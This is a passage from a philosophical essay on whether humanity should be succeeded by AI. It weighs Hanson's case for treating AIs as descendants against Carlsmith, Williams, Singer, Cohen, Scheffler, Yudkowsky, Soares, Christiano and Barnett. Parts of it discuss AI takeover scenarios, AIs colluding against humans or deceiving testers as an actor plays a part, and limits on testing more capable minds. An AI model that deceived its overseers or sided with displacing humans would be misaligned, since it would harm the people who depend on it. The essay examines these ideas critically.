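Human descendants may have more in common with us than equally distant AIs do. The humans will presumably still get hungry, raise children and fear death, unless they have engineered these things away. Mowshowitz told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, because of how biological humans work. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who also debated Hanson, suggested that an AI could have any values, whereas humans could not. Hanson replies that humans are more malleable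 than Grace thinks, and that although AIs could in principle want anything, the ones that succeed as products will want familiar things. This is a good reason to expect early AIs to resemble us, but a weaker reason to expect the same of the society a hundred years later, because most of the customers might be AIs by then.

The two societies also differ in lineage. The humans are our biological descendants, and after a thousand years of intermarriage, a person with children today might have descendants in most parts of the world. Hanson says AIs will literally be our descendants too. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defines a thing's descendants as later, similar things that it causes to exist and that tend to cause more such things in turn. This can happen through DNA or culture. By this definition, even a pebble that you kick into other pebbles has descendants, though not valuable ones, because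 they share little with you and soon stop rolling. Hanson thinks the descendants that most deserve indulgence inherit many of our features, need our support, do little harm to other descendants and are likely to spread. He expects advanced AIs to do well on all four criteria.

Hanson uses this definition to argue that hostility to AI is an evolutionary mistake. In another Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he compares it to people on Earth forbidding anyone to leave because settlers in space might one day outnumber them. He argues that since the settlers do not exist yet, there is no rival group to fear, only descendants who could live in either place. One of his readers objected that calling AIs descendants does not explain why we should care about them. That seems right to me, however biologists define the word. A woman does not love her grandchildren because they satisfy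 a definition, and she is free not to care equally about a machine even if natural selection would favor doing so.

Hanson cares much more about legal continuity. Neither society is likely to keep many of today's laws, but either could develop from them through inheritance, sale and peaceful reform, or through a seizure of power. He lists three differences between an ordinary unaligned future and one in which a single AI suddenly improves itself and conquers everything. The AI would consist of "metal and math", change would come faster, and one all-powerful AI would be less likely than a world of competitors to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubts that the material matters much, finds the speed implausible, and treats only the threat to property as a real loss. If AIs earned their wealth under the same rules as everyone else, he would not object to them running civilisation.

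The human strangers of the year 3000 cannot hurt people now alive, who will not live to see them. But people now alive would live through the start of the AI century, so speed matters even on Hanson's view. He hopes that older minds could retire and live off their investments, but he calls this far from assured. Most people own little of what an AI economy would need, such as hardware, energy and land. He warns that if AI suddenly took most jobs, most humans might starve without enough charity. He proposes insurance, bought in advance, that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of such assets. It would help only those who had a policy, and only while someone enforced it.

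### The premise about what AIs will do

In Carlsmith's reconstruction, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, published in January 2024, Hanson's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are likelier to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and likelier to have values that would leave the future almost worthless.
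2. AIs are not in fact likelier to do or to have any of these things.
3. So the greater fear of AIs is arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

The conclusion depends on the empirical claim that AIs are no more dangerous than future humans. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who differs from you in that he likes murder, and it is not bigotry to fear him. People can also worry about AI without feeling contempt for machines. Carlsmith notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent people warning of extinction, is happy to care about the welfare of sentient AIs and does not mind that they are made of silicon. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), allows that superintelligent AIs might be our "worthy descendants" but still sees a significant chance that they would cause human extinction.

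Forecasters disagree widely about the danger. Hanson cites a study in which the median AI expert gave a 3.9 per cent chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of prediction, gave 0.38 per cent. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Franzen worries more about humans using AI to oppress other humans. Any of these estimates may be wrong, but correcting them takes evidence about AI, not a diagnosis of the forecaster's feelings.

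Hanson does offer such evidence, though part of it is weaker now than when he wrote it. In August 2023 he wrote that AIs were at least decades from replacing humans in most job tasks, and much further from being able to kill everyone. Franzen reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Carlsmith instead disputes Hanson's claims about motives and law, which do not depend on how soon AI gains these abilities.

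Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs will have values like ours from the fact that developers will train them to fit into the human economy. An actor can play a part without sharing the character's values. Hanson replies that humans also behave oddly in unusual situations and deceive when they can get away with it, which is why organisations test and monitor them. But testing works best when testers understand the situation at least as well as those they test, which may not be the case when humans test much more capable minds.

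Grace raised the case of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips as an example of worthless values. Hanson called it a cartoonish extreme that no plausible selection process would favour. When Grace worried about a future without conscious experience, Hanson suggested that customers would pay at least 5 per cent more for assistants that really felt something, though Grace thought customers might prefer assistants that didn't.

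The claim about law is the most important, because law is supposed to protect us even if the AIs' values turn out badly. Carlsmith objects that Hanson assumes legal and social incentives will still constrain AIs once they hold most of the hard power. Retired people are safe partly because workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas no AI will grow up to be a human. Hanson could answer that AIs will become obsolete too, so they have reason to uphold rules that protect obsolete minds. But AIs might keep those rules for each other and drop them for us, much as European settlers respected one another's property while taking land from the people who already lived there.

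That worry assumes that AIs would act together against humans. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson by pointing out that clever people could gang up on everyone else but don't, because they have different interests and don't see themselves as one side. Anyone plotting a takeover would also have to recruit others, who might expose the plan. This is a fair criticism of stories that treat thousands of AIs as a single agent. Another commenter replies that the result might be much the same for us unless many of the AIs were reliably on our side. Rival AIs could fight each other over land and energy without caring about the people who lived there.

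### Descendants of a few companies

Even if AIs were peaceful, they might not be everyone's descendants. A handful of companies could train the models that a whole civilisation grows from, and most people would have no say in it. James Hughes makes a version of this objection in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026), and Hanson cannot easily attribute it to a fear of strange descendants. Hughes has spent years defending radical human enhancement against the bioethicist Nick Agar, and still supports it where it is gradual and democratic. He now thinks Agar's case succeeds against "completely alien machine minds, and the oligarchs building them".

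Hanson replies that we pass ourselves on through culture. He thinks AIs are inheriting almost everything in our culture that they can, and that customers help choose the AIs' values alongside the organisations that make them. A nurse who owns no shares in an AI company would still leave something to the AIs, through the language and habits they learned from people like her.

So the developers would not be the only ancestors, but people can leave a trace in AI without having a say in it. Conquerors have often kept the recipes and place names of the peoples they conquered. In his space analogy, Hanson also concedes that some hostility to space settlement might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. Someone who speaks a language that barely appears in the training data, and who owns nothing an AI economy needs, could object to AI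 for the same reason.

### Drift that people might want to slow

Hanson's comparison can also make the human future look worse. Suppose he is right that human values will drift until the world our descendants build seems worthless to us, even after we understand it and think it over. Carlsmith replies that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to steer human descendants more, and no new reason to steer AIs less.

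Hanson appeals to our gratitude that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, since nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we had not fixed their values. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but the arguments against it might have persuaded him. If so, stopping abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson cannot rely on this kind of agreement, because he denies that reason drives most changes in values.

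Steering the future also does not have to mean brainwashing anyone. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. If you divert the boulder to a button that creates Bill, you have not tampered with Sally's mind. Carlsmith admits that training today's AIs is less innocent, because it does not create a mind from scratch. He also shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling our successors.

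In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson tells Grace that reducing the risk of drift does not seem "feasible or fair", and that delay would probably make no difference in the long run. We raise children to resemble us but let them choose some things for themselves. He thinks it would have gone badly if people in 1960 had decided what all later computers could be like, or had thought about computers for twenty years before building any. He most fears a "quiet" civilisation that coordinates to prevent change, never leaves the solar system and slowly decays. He also warns that tight control over digital minds could provoke the revolt it was supposed to prevent.

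The worry about stagnation is serious, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that slowing drift is not feasible. A world that could coordinate well enough to stay at home for ever could surely slow some changes down. The example of computers is a reason not to fix every detail in advance, but a weaker reason not to pause to test a particular system. Parents who let their children choose a career don't usually let them choose whether to evict their grandparents, so fairness to our descendants need not include letting them displace us.

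Hanson does regret some drift. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him calling his own culture broken and himself "betrayed and adrift". He complains that modern cultures change quickly but face little competition, so they drift towards habits that make them less likely to survive, such as having few children. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he suggests that capitalism could correct this among AIs, provided people regard them as "neither sacred nor Satanic" and leave their cultures free to compete. A reader asked why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out altogether. Competition would reward AIs for keeping humans around only if humans were useful to them or the law penalized getting rid of humans, and Hanson's argument guarantees neither.

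## The case for loyalty to our own kind

Hanson regards partiality towards humans as a mistake, and Shiller asks fair-minded readers to set it aside. Some philosophers argue instead that people may favour humans because they are human, without having to show that humans are better than anyone else. They developed this view mostly in arguments about animals, usually against Peter Singer.

### Singer's argument and its gap

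Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) made speciesism a standard topic in ethics. He starts from the principle of equal consideration of interests, which is that we should give the same weight to like interests, whoever has them. Jaquet's *What's Wrong with Speciesism* illustrates this with Hugh, a human, who gets exactly as much out of listening to Chopin as Pete, a pig, gets out of wallowing in mud. Under the principle, Pete's interest in wallowing counts for as much as Hugh's interest in listening to Chopin, but this doesn't mean we must treat them the same way.

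Singer argues that we already accept the principle among humans. People differ in intelligence and strength, so when we say that all humans are equal, we must mean that their interests deserve equal weight. A racist breaks the principle by giving less weight to the interests of other races, and Singer thinks a speciesist makes the same mistake about other species.

Abilities such as language and moral reasoning are a weak basis for putting humans ahead of pigs, because some humans lack them too. A person with a severe cognitive impairment may never speak or make plans. Anyone who bases human priority on such abilities must either accept that this person counts for no more than a pig or admit that the abilities weren't the real reason. The abilities are an even weaker basis for putting humans ahead of artificial minds, which might reason better than any human.

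Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, came to doubt Singer's argument after long finding it compelling. As Jaquet reconstructs the objection, the problem lies in what "like" means in Singer's principle that like interests deserve equal consideration. If it means that the interests matter equally to the well-being of those who have them, the principle seems false. Many people think an innocent person's misery in prison matters more than the equal misery of someone guilty of a horrible crime, and most think parents should put their own child's interests before a stranger's. If "like" instead means alike in every morally relevant way, the principle avoids this problem but doesn't settle the disputed question of whether being human is morally relevant.

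Singer answered that utilitarians can justify punishing the guilty because punishment deters crime. Jaquet, who also thinks speciesism is wrong, considers this irrelevant because the intuition is that deserved suffering matters less, whether or not it deters anyone. He considers weakening the principle to require only that equal interests matter equally in themselves. Parents could then still put their children first, but humans could put humans first in the same way. Philosophers call this position indexical speciesism, and it is essentially the kinship reason for wanting a human future.

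Jaquet therefore gives another argument against speciesism. He argues that we should give equal weight to the equal interests of beings that differ only in merely biological respects, such as skin colour or sex, and that species is one of these. He uses an example from the philosopher James Rachels, in which pupils on Earth mistreat a teacher from Mars who has a human-like mind in a different kind of body. If the pupils' only reason is the teacher's body, they have no excuse. The same argument could apply to an artificial mind, so a loyalist needs something besides biology that connects humans to one another.

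### Counting persons instead of humans

Kagan thinks most people rank humans above animals because they care about persons, roughly beings that are rational and self-aware, and he doesn't consider this speciesism. In a lecture described in *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, he used the example of Superman, whom nobody considers less important for belonging to another species. To cover impaired humans, he extends the extra moral weight to anyone who could have been a person, even if they never became one. He calls this view modal personism, but he is not confident that anyone can adequately defend it.

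A child who suffered brain damage at birth could have grown up to reason. This is less clearly true of someone whose impairment is genetic, if having those genes is part of being that individual. In *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, Lloyd (2021) disputes a more basic step, Kagan's view that our intuitions about certain thought experiments show that a harm is worse when it happens to a typical human than when an equally severe one happens to a lower animal.

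Even if modal personism succeeds, it gives humans no priority over a rational, self-aware artificial mind, since such a mind would, like Superman, be a person without being human. In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Kagan ties moral status to capacities for well-being and agency, so minds with far greater capacities than ours might even count for more than we do.

### Williams and the missing point of view

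Bernard Williams wanted to defend the ordinary conviction that being human matters, without first finding a human ability that justifies it. His essay *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006, three years after his death, starts from the claim that the universe has no point of view. People once believed that humans mattered absolutely, because God or the cosmos took an interest in them. Some who have given up that belief conclude that human life is insignificant. Williams calls this a muddle, because it treats us as having failed a test of cosmic significance when no such test exists. Things can still be important to someone, and humans are important to humans. A person can put humans first without thinking that humans are better than other creatures.

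Critics answer that "it's a human being" is then no more of a reason than "he's white". Williams points out that people use the two differently. Racists who had to justify themselves usually added claims about intelligence or character, which were false and helped keep the racists in power. People who rush to a burning building because there are humans inside don't add any claim about what humans can do. Williams grants that this difference doesn't prove the preference for humans isn't a prejudice, since a critic could say it only shows how deep the prejudice goes.

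He in turn asks the critics why rationality or self-awareness should matter morally if being human does not. If they answer that we value those traits, he can reply that we value human beings too. If they answer that a world containing such traits is simply better, they have brought back the cosmic scale of importance.

Julian Savulescu replied to Williams in *The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings* (2009), which argues that we may have duties to beings far more capable than ourselves. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, takes Williams's side but quotes Savulescu at length. Savulescu thinks we have reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, even if nobody disapproves of it and no cosmic order endorses this reason. He also points out that racists could have cited race alone as their reason, in the way Williams describes, without offering excuses. Grau answers that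 Williams was describing how people actually think. He adds that if reasons can exist independently of what we care about, some might be reasons for humans to care about humanity.

The point about independent reasons is fair, but Savulescu's comparison with racism still has force. If people in some society rescued members of their own race first, said so openly and felt no need to explain, their attitude would have the structure that Williams found in ours. We would still object, because the people left behind could ask for a reason and would deserve one. Williams notes that other animals can't ask for justifications, so humans have never had to justify themselves to another kind of creature, but machines that can argue may change that.

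Williams also attacks the impartial observer, an imaginary figure who takes in everyone's suffering equally and whom utilitarians use to correct our favouritism. He thinks that taking in all the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, would be unbearable, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that this observer has ignored happiness. Grau doubts that happiness would much console a sane agent who felt all that pain. But impartial people don't have to feel everything they weigh. A nurse who sorts casualties after a train crash doesn't share each patient's pain, and would do the job worse by trying to.

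### The aliens who know better

Williams ends by imagining visitors from another planet. Hostile visitors would raise no hard ethical question, since we would simply defend ourselves. The harder case is visitors who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

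Humans would split over this into those who would go along with it, whom Williams calls "collaborators", and those who would not, whom he calls "resisters". He expects utilitarians to be among the collaborators. The resisters would campaign under a slogan like "Defend humanity". He compares them to a people defending its identity against a group that wants to absorb it, and thinks their appeal to humanity shows that loyalty to our species is an ethical idea we already have. We seldom need to state it, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in return.

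Sharing moral principles with the aliens might not settle the matter, because two kinds of being can agree about justice and still be unable to live together. They might do better to sign a non-aggression pact and keep their distance. Williams then supposes that the collaborators are right to accept management by the aliens, and imagines the aliens deciding that humans are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A collaborator who objected could not be sure that the objection was more than another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

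The word "collaborator" recalls occupied Europe and implies betrayal. As Williams describes them, collaborators judge their own people by a standard that gives no weight to being human. He warns that anyone who hopes to justify every part of human life by that standard will end up either deceiving themselves or hating humanity.

Singer accepts the challenge in a reply that Grau quotes. He calls it fantastic to suppose that a fair and well-informed judge would want humanity gone, but says that if one did, we should reject our tribal instincts and side with what is right. Savulescu is less direct. He allows that people might resist out of self-interest, but also says we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Grau objects that appealing to self-interest changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether impartial morality could justify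 resistance.

Impartial morality can often justify resisting the aliens, because it need not be utilitarian. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill a person to create a better world, or to alter a person's mind without consent, can resist without appealing to species, and would defend Martians on the same grounds. Loyalty makes a difference mainly when nobody's rights are at stake, as when humans dwindle by choice and machines inherit the Earth. A loyalist can mourn that outcome and try to persuade people to have children, but Williams's question gives people who lack this loyalty little reason to acquire it.

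### Whether a species is like a family

In 2025, Nina Panickssery tried to make this loyalty feel familiar by comparing the replacement of humanity to killing or sterilising one's relatives to make way for better people. The example is persuasive partly because killing people, or sterilising them against their will, is wrong whoever they are. To test whether kinship matters by itself, we have to remove the violence. Suppose all of Panickssery's cousins decide not to have children and leave the family home to delightful strangers. A relative might well be sad, but few people would say the cousins had done anything wrong.

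Families also show that descent matters less than it first appears. Jaquet imagines that Jim, who is infertile, steals Sam's sperm and inseminates his partner Pam, who gives birth to Jill. Sam is Jill's biological father, but Jim has a father's duties. A parent also should not favour a biological child over an adopted one just because of biology. If parenthood depends on taking responsibility for a child and sharing a life with it, common descent can't support the analogy between family and species, and a successionist may ask whether humanity could adopt its machines. A loyalist can answer that adoption adds a child to a family and isn't meant to let the rest of the family die out.

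Shared history may be a better basis for loyalty than descent. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, look for the most plausible version of the view, though they doubt that it can support much. They imagine someone who can save either a brother drowning on one side of a pier or two strangers on the other. Being his brother may justify saving him first, but being of the same race would not. The philosopher John Cottingham explains the difference by asking which loyalties belong in most plausible blueprints for human flourishing. Pugh and colleagues object that this would excuse racism in any world where racism helped people flourish. They ask instead whether a relationship is valuable for its own sake. They suggest that humans may have such a relationship because only humans share the part of history in which our ancestors developed the abilities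 that make us persons.

The examples Pugh and colleagues give suggest that this loyalty is weak. In one, a permanently unconscious human and a benevolent alien with all the capacities of a person are in different rooms of a burning building, and there is time to save only one. Pugh and colleagues think we must save the alien. If the human is also a person, they find it at least plausible that we may save the human. Shared history is a tie-breaker here, and they allow that claims based on personhood might always take priority over it. Jeff McMahan, whom they cite, thinks species membership could justify doing at most "marginally more" for our own kind.

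A tie-breaker could still decide between ten billion human lives and ten billion artificial lives that go equally well. It would be much less useful against Shiller's argument, in which artificial minds live far better lives than we do, unless one denies that how well beings would live gives us any reason to create them. The basis for the tie-breaker is also open to doubt. Pugh and colleagues acknowledge that Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, who both defend partiality in general, are sceptical that it extends to humanity. AI systems trained on human writing are also part of our cultural history, though only its latest part.

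### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. This reason for preserving humanity doesn't require the species to resemble a family. One form of the bias is to value a thing as the particular thing it is. Pugh and colleagues illustrate it with a plan to demolish the Great Pyramid and build a more beautiful one on the same spot. Someone could reasonably object while admitting that the new pyramid would be better. Another form is to value a thing because of its relation to oneself, as a family might keep a rickety dining table that a much-loved relative built.

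Cohen applied both forms to humans, who have a certain kind of value and are also "us". He didn't want to remove all our bad traits, even by harmless genetic means, because traits such as envy are part of what makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish.

Cohen accepts that a large enough improvement can justify replacing something valuable, though people may then rightly mourn what has gone. Critics suspect that this preference for keeping existing valuable things is simply status quo bias. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares three ways of justifying it and favours the one he calls object-affecting. On this view, roughly, destroying a valuable thing is bad for that thing, but a better thing that is never made loses nothing. Person-affecting views treat future generations in a similar way.

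If humanity fades away peacefully, it is hard to say which existing thing has been destroyed. The people alive today will die in either future, so the thing destroyed has to be something that outlasts them, such as the species or a culture. Cohen's bias in favour of existing valuable things also protects humans only while they are the incumbents. A machine civilisation that had lasted a thousand years would be one of those things too, so the same bias would count against replacing it with humans.

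The bias is an even weaker objection to transformation. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, argue that it may even support enhancements that preserve valuable features of human beings. Extending healthy life, for example, would let people keep abilities they now lose as they age.

Scheffler, despite his doubts about partiality for the species, gives a well-known reason for wanting people to come after us. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considers the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody in that world dies early, yet Scheffler expects many people would lose heart. It would seem pointless to start research on a cancer that will take decades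 to cure, and perhaps also to write a novel or reform a school. We accept fairly calmly that everyone now alive will die, but the thought that nobody will follow them appals us. Scheffler concludes that much of what we do has value for us only because we expect strangers to live after us.

Danaher suggests that artificial offspring could follow us, and they could carry on some of our projects, such as finishing a mathematician's proof. But they would have no use for a cure for human cancer, and a poet who writes in Welsh may want Welsh readers, not just a machine that can parse the poems. Scheffler's argument gives us reason to want successors who would care about our projects, and for some projects those successors would have to be human.

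### Who the loyalty is for

These arguments support loyalty to different things. Loyalty to the people now alive rules out killing them or leaving them destitute. If Scheffler is right, it also gives us a reason not to make them the last generation, because their own lives would lose much of their point. But it gives us little reason to care whether there are humans in the year 3000, unless people now alive have projects that reach that far.

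Loyalty to the species does extend that far, but too little would satisfy it. Suppose that machines raised humans from frozen embryos on a distant planet, taught them no human language and kept them comfortable in a reserve. *Homo sapiens* would continue, but few people who want a human future would think they had got it.

Savulescu imagines us discovering that half the human population is made of silicon. He expects that we wouldn't be very bothered, and infers that species doesn't matter to us. Grau agrees that the scientific idea of a species doesn't matter here, but thinks our everyday idea of a human being does, and that it would include the silicon half. Grau's distinction answers the charge that Williams rests ethics on who can breed with whom. It also means that loyalty to humanity might one day cover some artificial minds, if they had lived among us as the silicon half had.

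Loyalty to a shared form of life has its own problem, because it leaves some humans out. Jaquet points out that a human who has lived in isolation belongs to the species but not to the human community. The community seems to matter more than the species, which seems morally arbitrary, but it may also include some machines. A loyalist could treat the shared life as the reason for loyalty and still give everyone born human a claim to a place in it. Countries do something similar when they grant citizenship at birth and also let newcomers apply.

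### What loyalty permits

Partiality mainly affects whom we help first. The person at the pier may save his brother before two strangers, but he may not push a stranger under to keep his brother afloat. A country may spend more on its own schools than on foreign ones, but it may not declare that foreigners have no rights. In the same way, loyal humans could keep some land and energy for human use and decline to hand over their institutions, but they could not ignore the suffering of artificial minds able to suffer. Anyone who wanted to deny those minds moral status would have to argue for that separately and answer Singer.

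Declining to create such minds is easier to defend, just as a couple with three children don't need a theory to justify not having a fourth. Humans who want to keep their place also have a reason not to create rivals with strong claims on the world's resources, since an impartial person might have to put those claims first. Stopping other people from building artificial minds is harder to justify, because it restricts what they may do. A ban needs reasons they could accept, and danger to third parties is a better reason than some people's attachment to their own kind.

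If artificial minds are persons, getting rid of them once they exist is killing rather than preventing their existence, and nobody may kill strangers to make room for relatives. A fair loyalist would hold machines to the same limits. A machine could favour other machines when deciding whom to help first, but it could not get rid of humans to make room for them.

### Dignity as a different ground

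Many people who want humans to stay in charge of AI appeal to human dignity instead of loyalty. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. That October, he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026).

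In Catholic teaching, every human being has dignity because God made humans in his image. This dignity does not depend on the ability to reason, so people with severe cognitive impairments have it too. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer (2016) discusses a related view, that a being's interests count for more if typical adults of its species are persons. He notes that advocates of natural law ethics, a tradition with deep Catholic roots, commonly defend this view and that their critics have already answered them at length.

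*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its endorsers include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the campaign group Pause AI. They probably don't all agree on why humans matter, and they don't have to. Someone can oppose handing control to AI because people ought to govern themselves, without believing that humans matter more than every other possible mind or that the species must last for ever.

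Unlike loyalty, belief in human dignity is a belief about moral status. Williams thought it an illusion that humans matter absolutely, but he observed that they would if God were specially concerned with them. He and the Pope could both resist the managerial aliens, but a believer in human dignity like the Pope holds that the aliens should respect it too, while a loyalist like Williams can admit that the aliens have just as much reason to favour their own kind.

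The two views can also disagree about how to treat humans. Suppose birth rates fell so far that humanity would die out unless governments forced people to have children. Loyalty to the species would give governments some reason to use force, but respect for dignity would rule out using people as breeding stock, even to save humanity. Dignity belongs to people who exist, though, so by itself it doesn't require that there always be more of them. Someone who cared only about dignity could accept a last generation that freely chose to be the last.

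## The case that values, not the species, should continue

Unlike loyalists and believers in human dignity, some of the best-known opponents of replacement do not give humans a special place. They would welcome a galaxy full of minds unlike ours, but they think that handing the future to whatever AI people happen to build first would probably waste it. Their argument develops the safekeeping reason in detail. They want certain values to continue, and humans matter to their argument mainly because humans hold those values and machines might not.

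### Concern for strange minds

A cosmopolitan about minds thinks any mind able to enjoy its life can matter, whatever its body and however odd its tastes. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a cosmopolitan critic who finds it bigoted to bind the future to the prejudices of "four-limbed Squishy Things". Yudkowsky answers that he has no objection to a civilisation of strange beings whose life stories he could never understand, and that he expects one if things go right. But he thinks an AI that did not inherit human values in detail would very probably make the universe dull.

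Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, makes a similar case in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Soares likes vanilla ice cream but doesn't need an AI to like it too. He also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and alien minds to feel alien satisfaction when they get what they want. This second wish is much broader, but it is still one that humans happen to have. For example, a person can think fondly of an ant queen and hope that she fulfils her desires, but she won't feel the same way about the person.

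The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Concern for other minds is a value that some minds have and others lack.
2. Intelligence does not supply it. An AI could understand the concern without sharing it, as a con artist understands what a victim hopes for.
3. So an AI may well lack this concern unless its makers succeed in giving it one, and it would then have no reason of its own to fill the future with good lives.
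4. An impartial person wants the future to contain good lives, whoever lives them.

Therefore, an impartial person has reason to oppose handing the future to such an AI. None of the steps refers to species, and a Martian who cared about strange minds could accept all of them.

In the comments on Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed a stronger version of the third step, the claim that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all. Humans care slightly about what weak creatures want, even those with nothing to offer, and Christiano sees no good argument that AIs would lack even a trace of this concern. A trace might be enough for them to leave us alone with a trillionth of the universe's resources. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. Soares replied that a powerful mind might help us in ways we would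 hate. He said he would not simply give fish what they want if he could use the same money to help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. Christiano answered that most people would try another plan if they learned that the creatures they were helping hated the first one.

Christiano seems right about ordinary kindness, but a trace of it in an AI would protect only the humans on their small reserve. The AI's main goals would still determine what happened everywhere else, where Soares and Yudkowsky think nearly all the value is at stake.

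Another commenter suggested that humans became cosmopolitan because they evolved in groups where helping others benefited the helper, so training AIs in similar conditions might be enough. If so, cosmopolitan values would be easy to instill, though somebody would still have to set up the right training. *Epistle to the Successor*, a 2025 letter to a future AI, includes an appeal to self-interest that might sway even an AI with no concern for others. It warns that the AI's designers may have hidden something in its programming that would harm it if it turned on humans.

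### How losing one value could ruin the rest

Yudkowsky also claims that value is fragile, meaning that a future missing a single part of what humans care about could lose almost all its worth. An AI with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find one superb experience and replay it forever. An AI that wanted the feeling of discovery or love, but didn't care whether either was real, might spend eternity in a pleasant illusion. And an AI that valued discovery but not experience might fill the universe with real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last kind of mind is possible.

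Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would not necessarily find the repetition pointless, because the dislike of repetition is a human taste and not a law of reason. A diner who wants only to maximise lifetime enjoyment, and whose pleasure in a dish never fades, should try enough restaurants to find an excellent dish and then order it every night. Most of us would get bored, because evolution gave us a desire for novelty for its own sake. A mind without that desire could repeat the same experience without making a mistake by its own standards.

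The more general argument for fragility is called extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. Two goals can lead to the same choices in ordinary cases and different choices in extreme ones. Sweetness was a fair sign of nourishment among the foods our ancestors could find, but someone who searched all possible substances for the sweetest would end up with an artificial sweetener that contained no nourishment. Similarly, an AI that could rearrange whole galaxies might choose something we would find worthless, even if its goals had matched ours in everyday life.

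In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith says this argument does not prove that an AI's values must be exactly right, and cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific. Removing boredom is a large change, and a civilisation that liked novelty slightly less than we do might be nearly as good as ours. The argument also works best for a single agent that can push its goal to the limit, because many AIs with mixed goals would get in each other's way.

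Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), doubts that the AIs people actually build would be so alien, even if attempts to align them fell short. These AIs learn largely from human writing, so he expects their preferences to resemble human ones without matching them. He also expects sophisticated AIs to be conscious. Many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Consciousness may therefore have arisen more than once.

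Barnett adds that an arbitrary goal can give someone real satisfaction. He sees no more moral worth in a person's desire for a luxury watch than in an AI's desire for a paperclip, and a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers might enjoy its work. He also doesn't think humans would do much better by utilitarian standards, because most people want wealth and comfort for themselves and their families, prefer to leave nature alone, and breed animals mainly to eat them. He concludes that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer aligned AIs to unaligned ones.

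The watch example shows that silly goals don't make a life worthless. It is less convincing as a reason not to care who runs the future. If an AI cares only about paperclips, the number of happy workers depends on whether happy workers make paperclips more cheaply. Barnett thinks this would depend on cost in a human economy too, but at least some humans would object if the cheapest workers were miserable.

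### Which AIs would be good successors

Christiano asks how good it would be if an unaligned AI spread through the universe and got what it wanted, a question that falls between Yudkowsky's alarm and Barnett's doubts. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI.

Christiano warns against confusing an AI that deserves our concern with an AI that wants good things. A cruel man in pain should get a painkiller, but his pain is no reason to make him president. Christiano fears that people who rightly worry about mistreating conscious AIs will come to accept whatever those AIs choose to do, especially if companies design them to be sympathetic. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he says we could compare AIs to corporations as easily as to children, and imagine an "automated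 PepsiCo" spreading through the universe to maximise something like profit. He thinks neither comparison is accurate.

Christiano also thinks some unaligned AIs could be good successors. He would hesitate to harm a civilisation on Alpha Centauri to benefit people on Earth, because he would want its members to treat us the same way. If engineers could rerun evolution on a computer and produce beings with a history much like ours, he thinks those beings might be good successors. He guessed that unaligned AI would on average recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align it, though he thought further reflection could move that figure to zero or above 90 per cent. He still regarded a good successor as a plan B, since humans with an aligned AI could decide later to hand over the future.

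### Separating facts from loyalty

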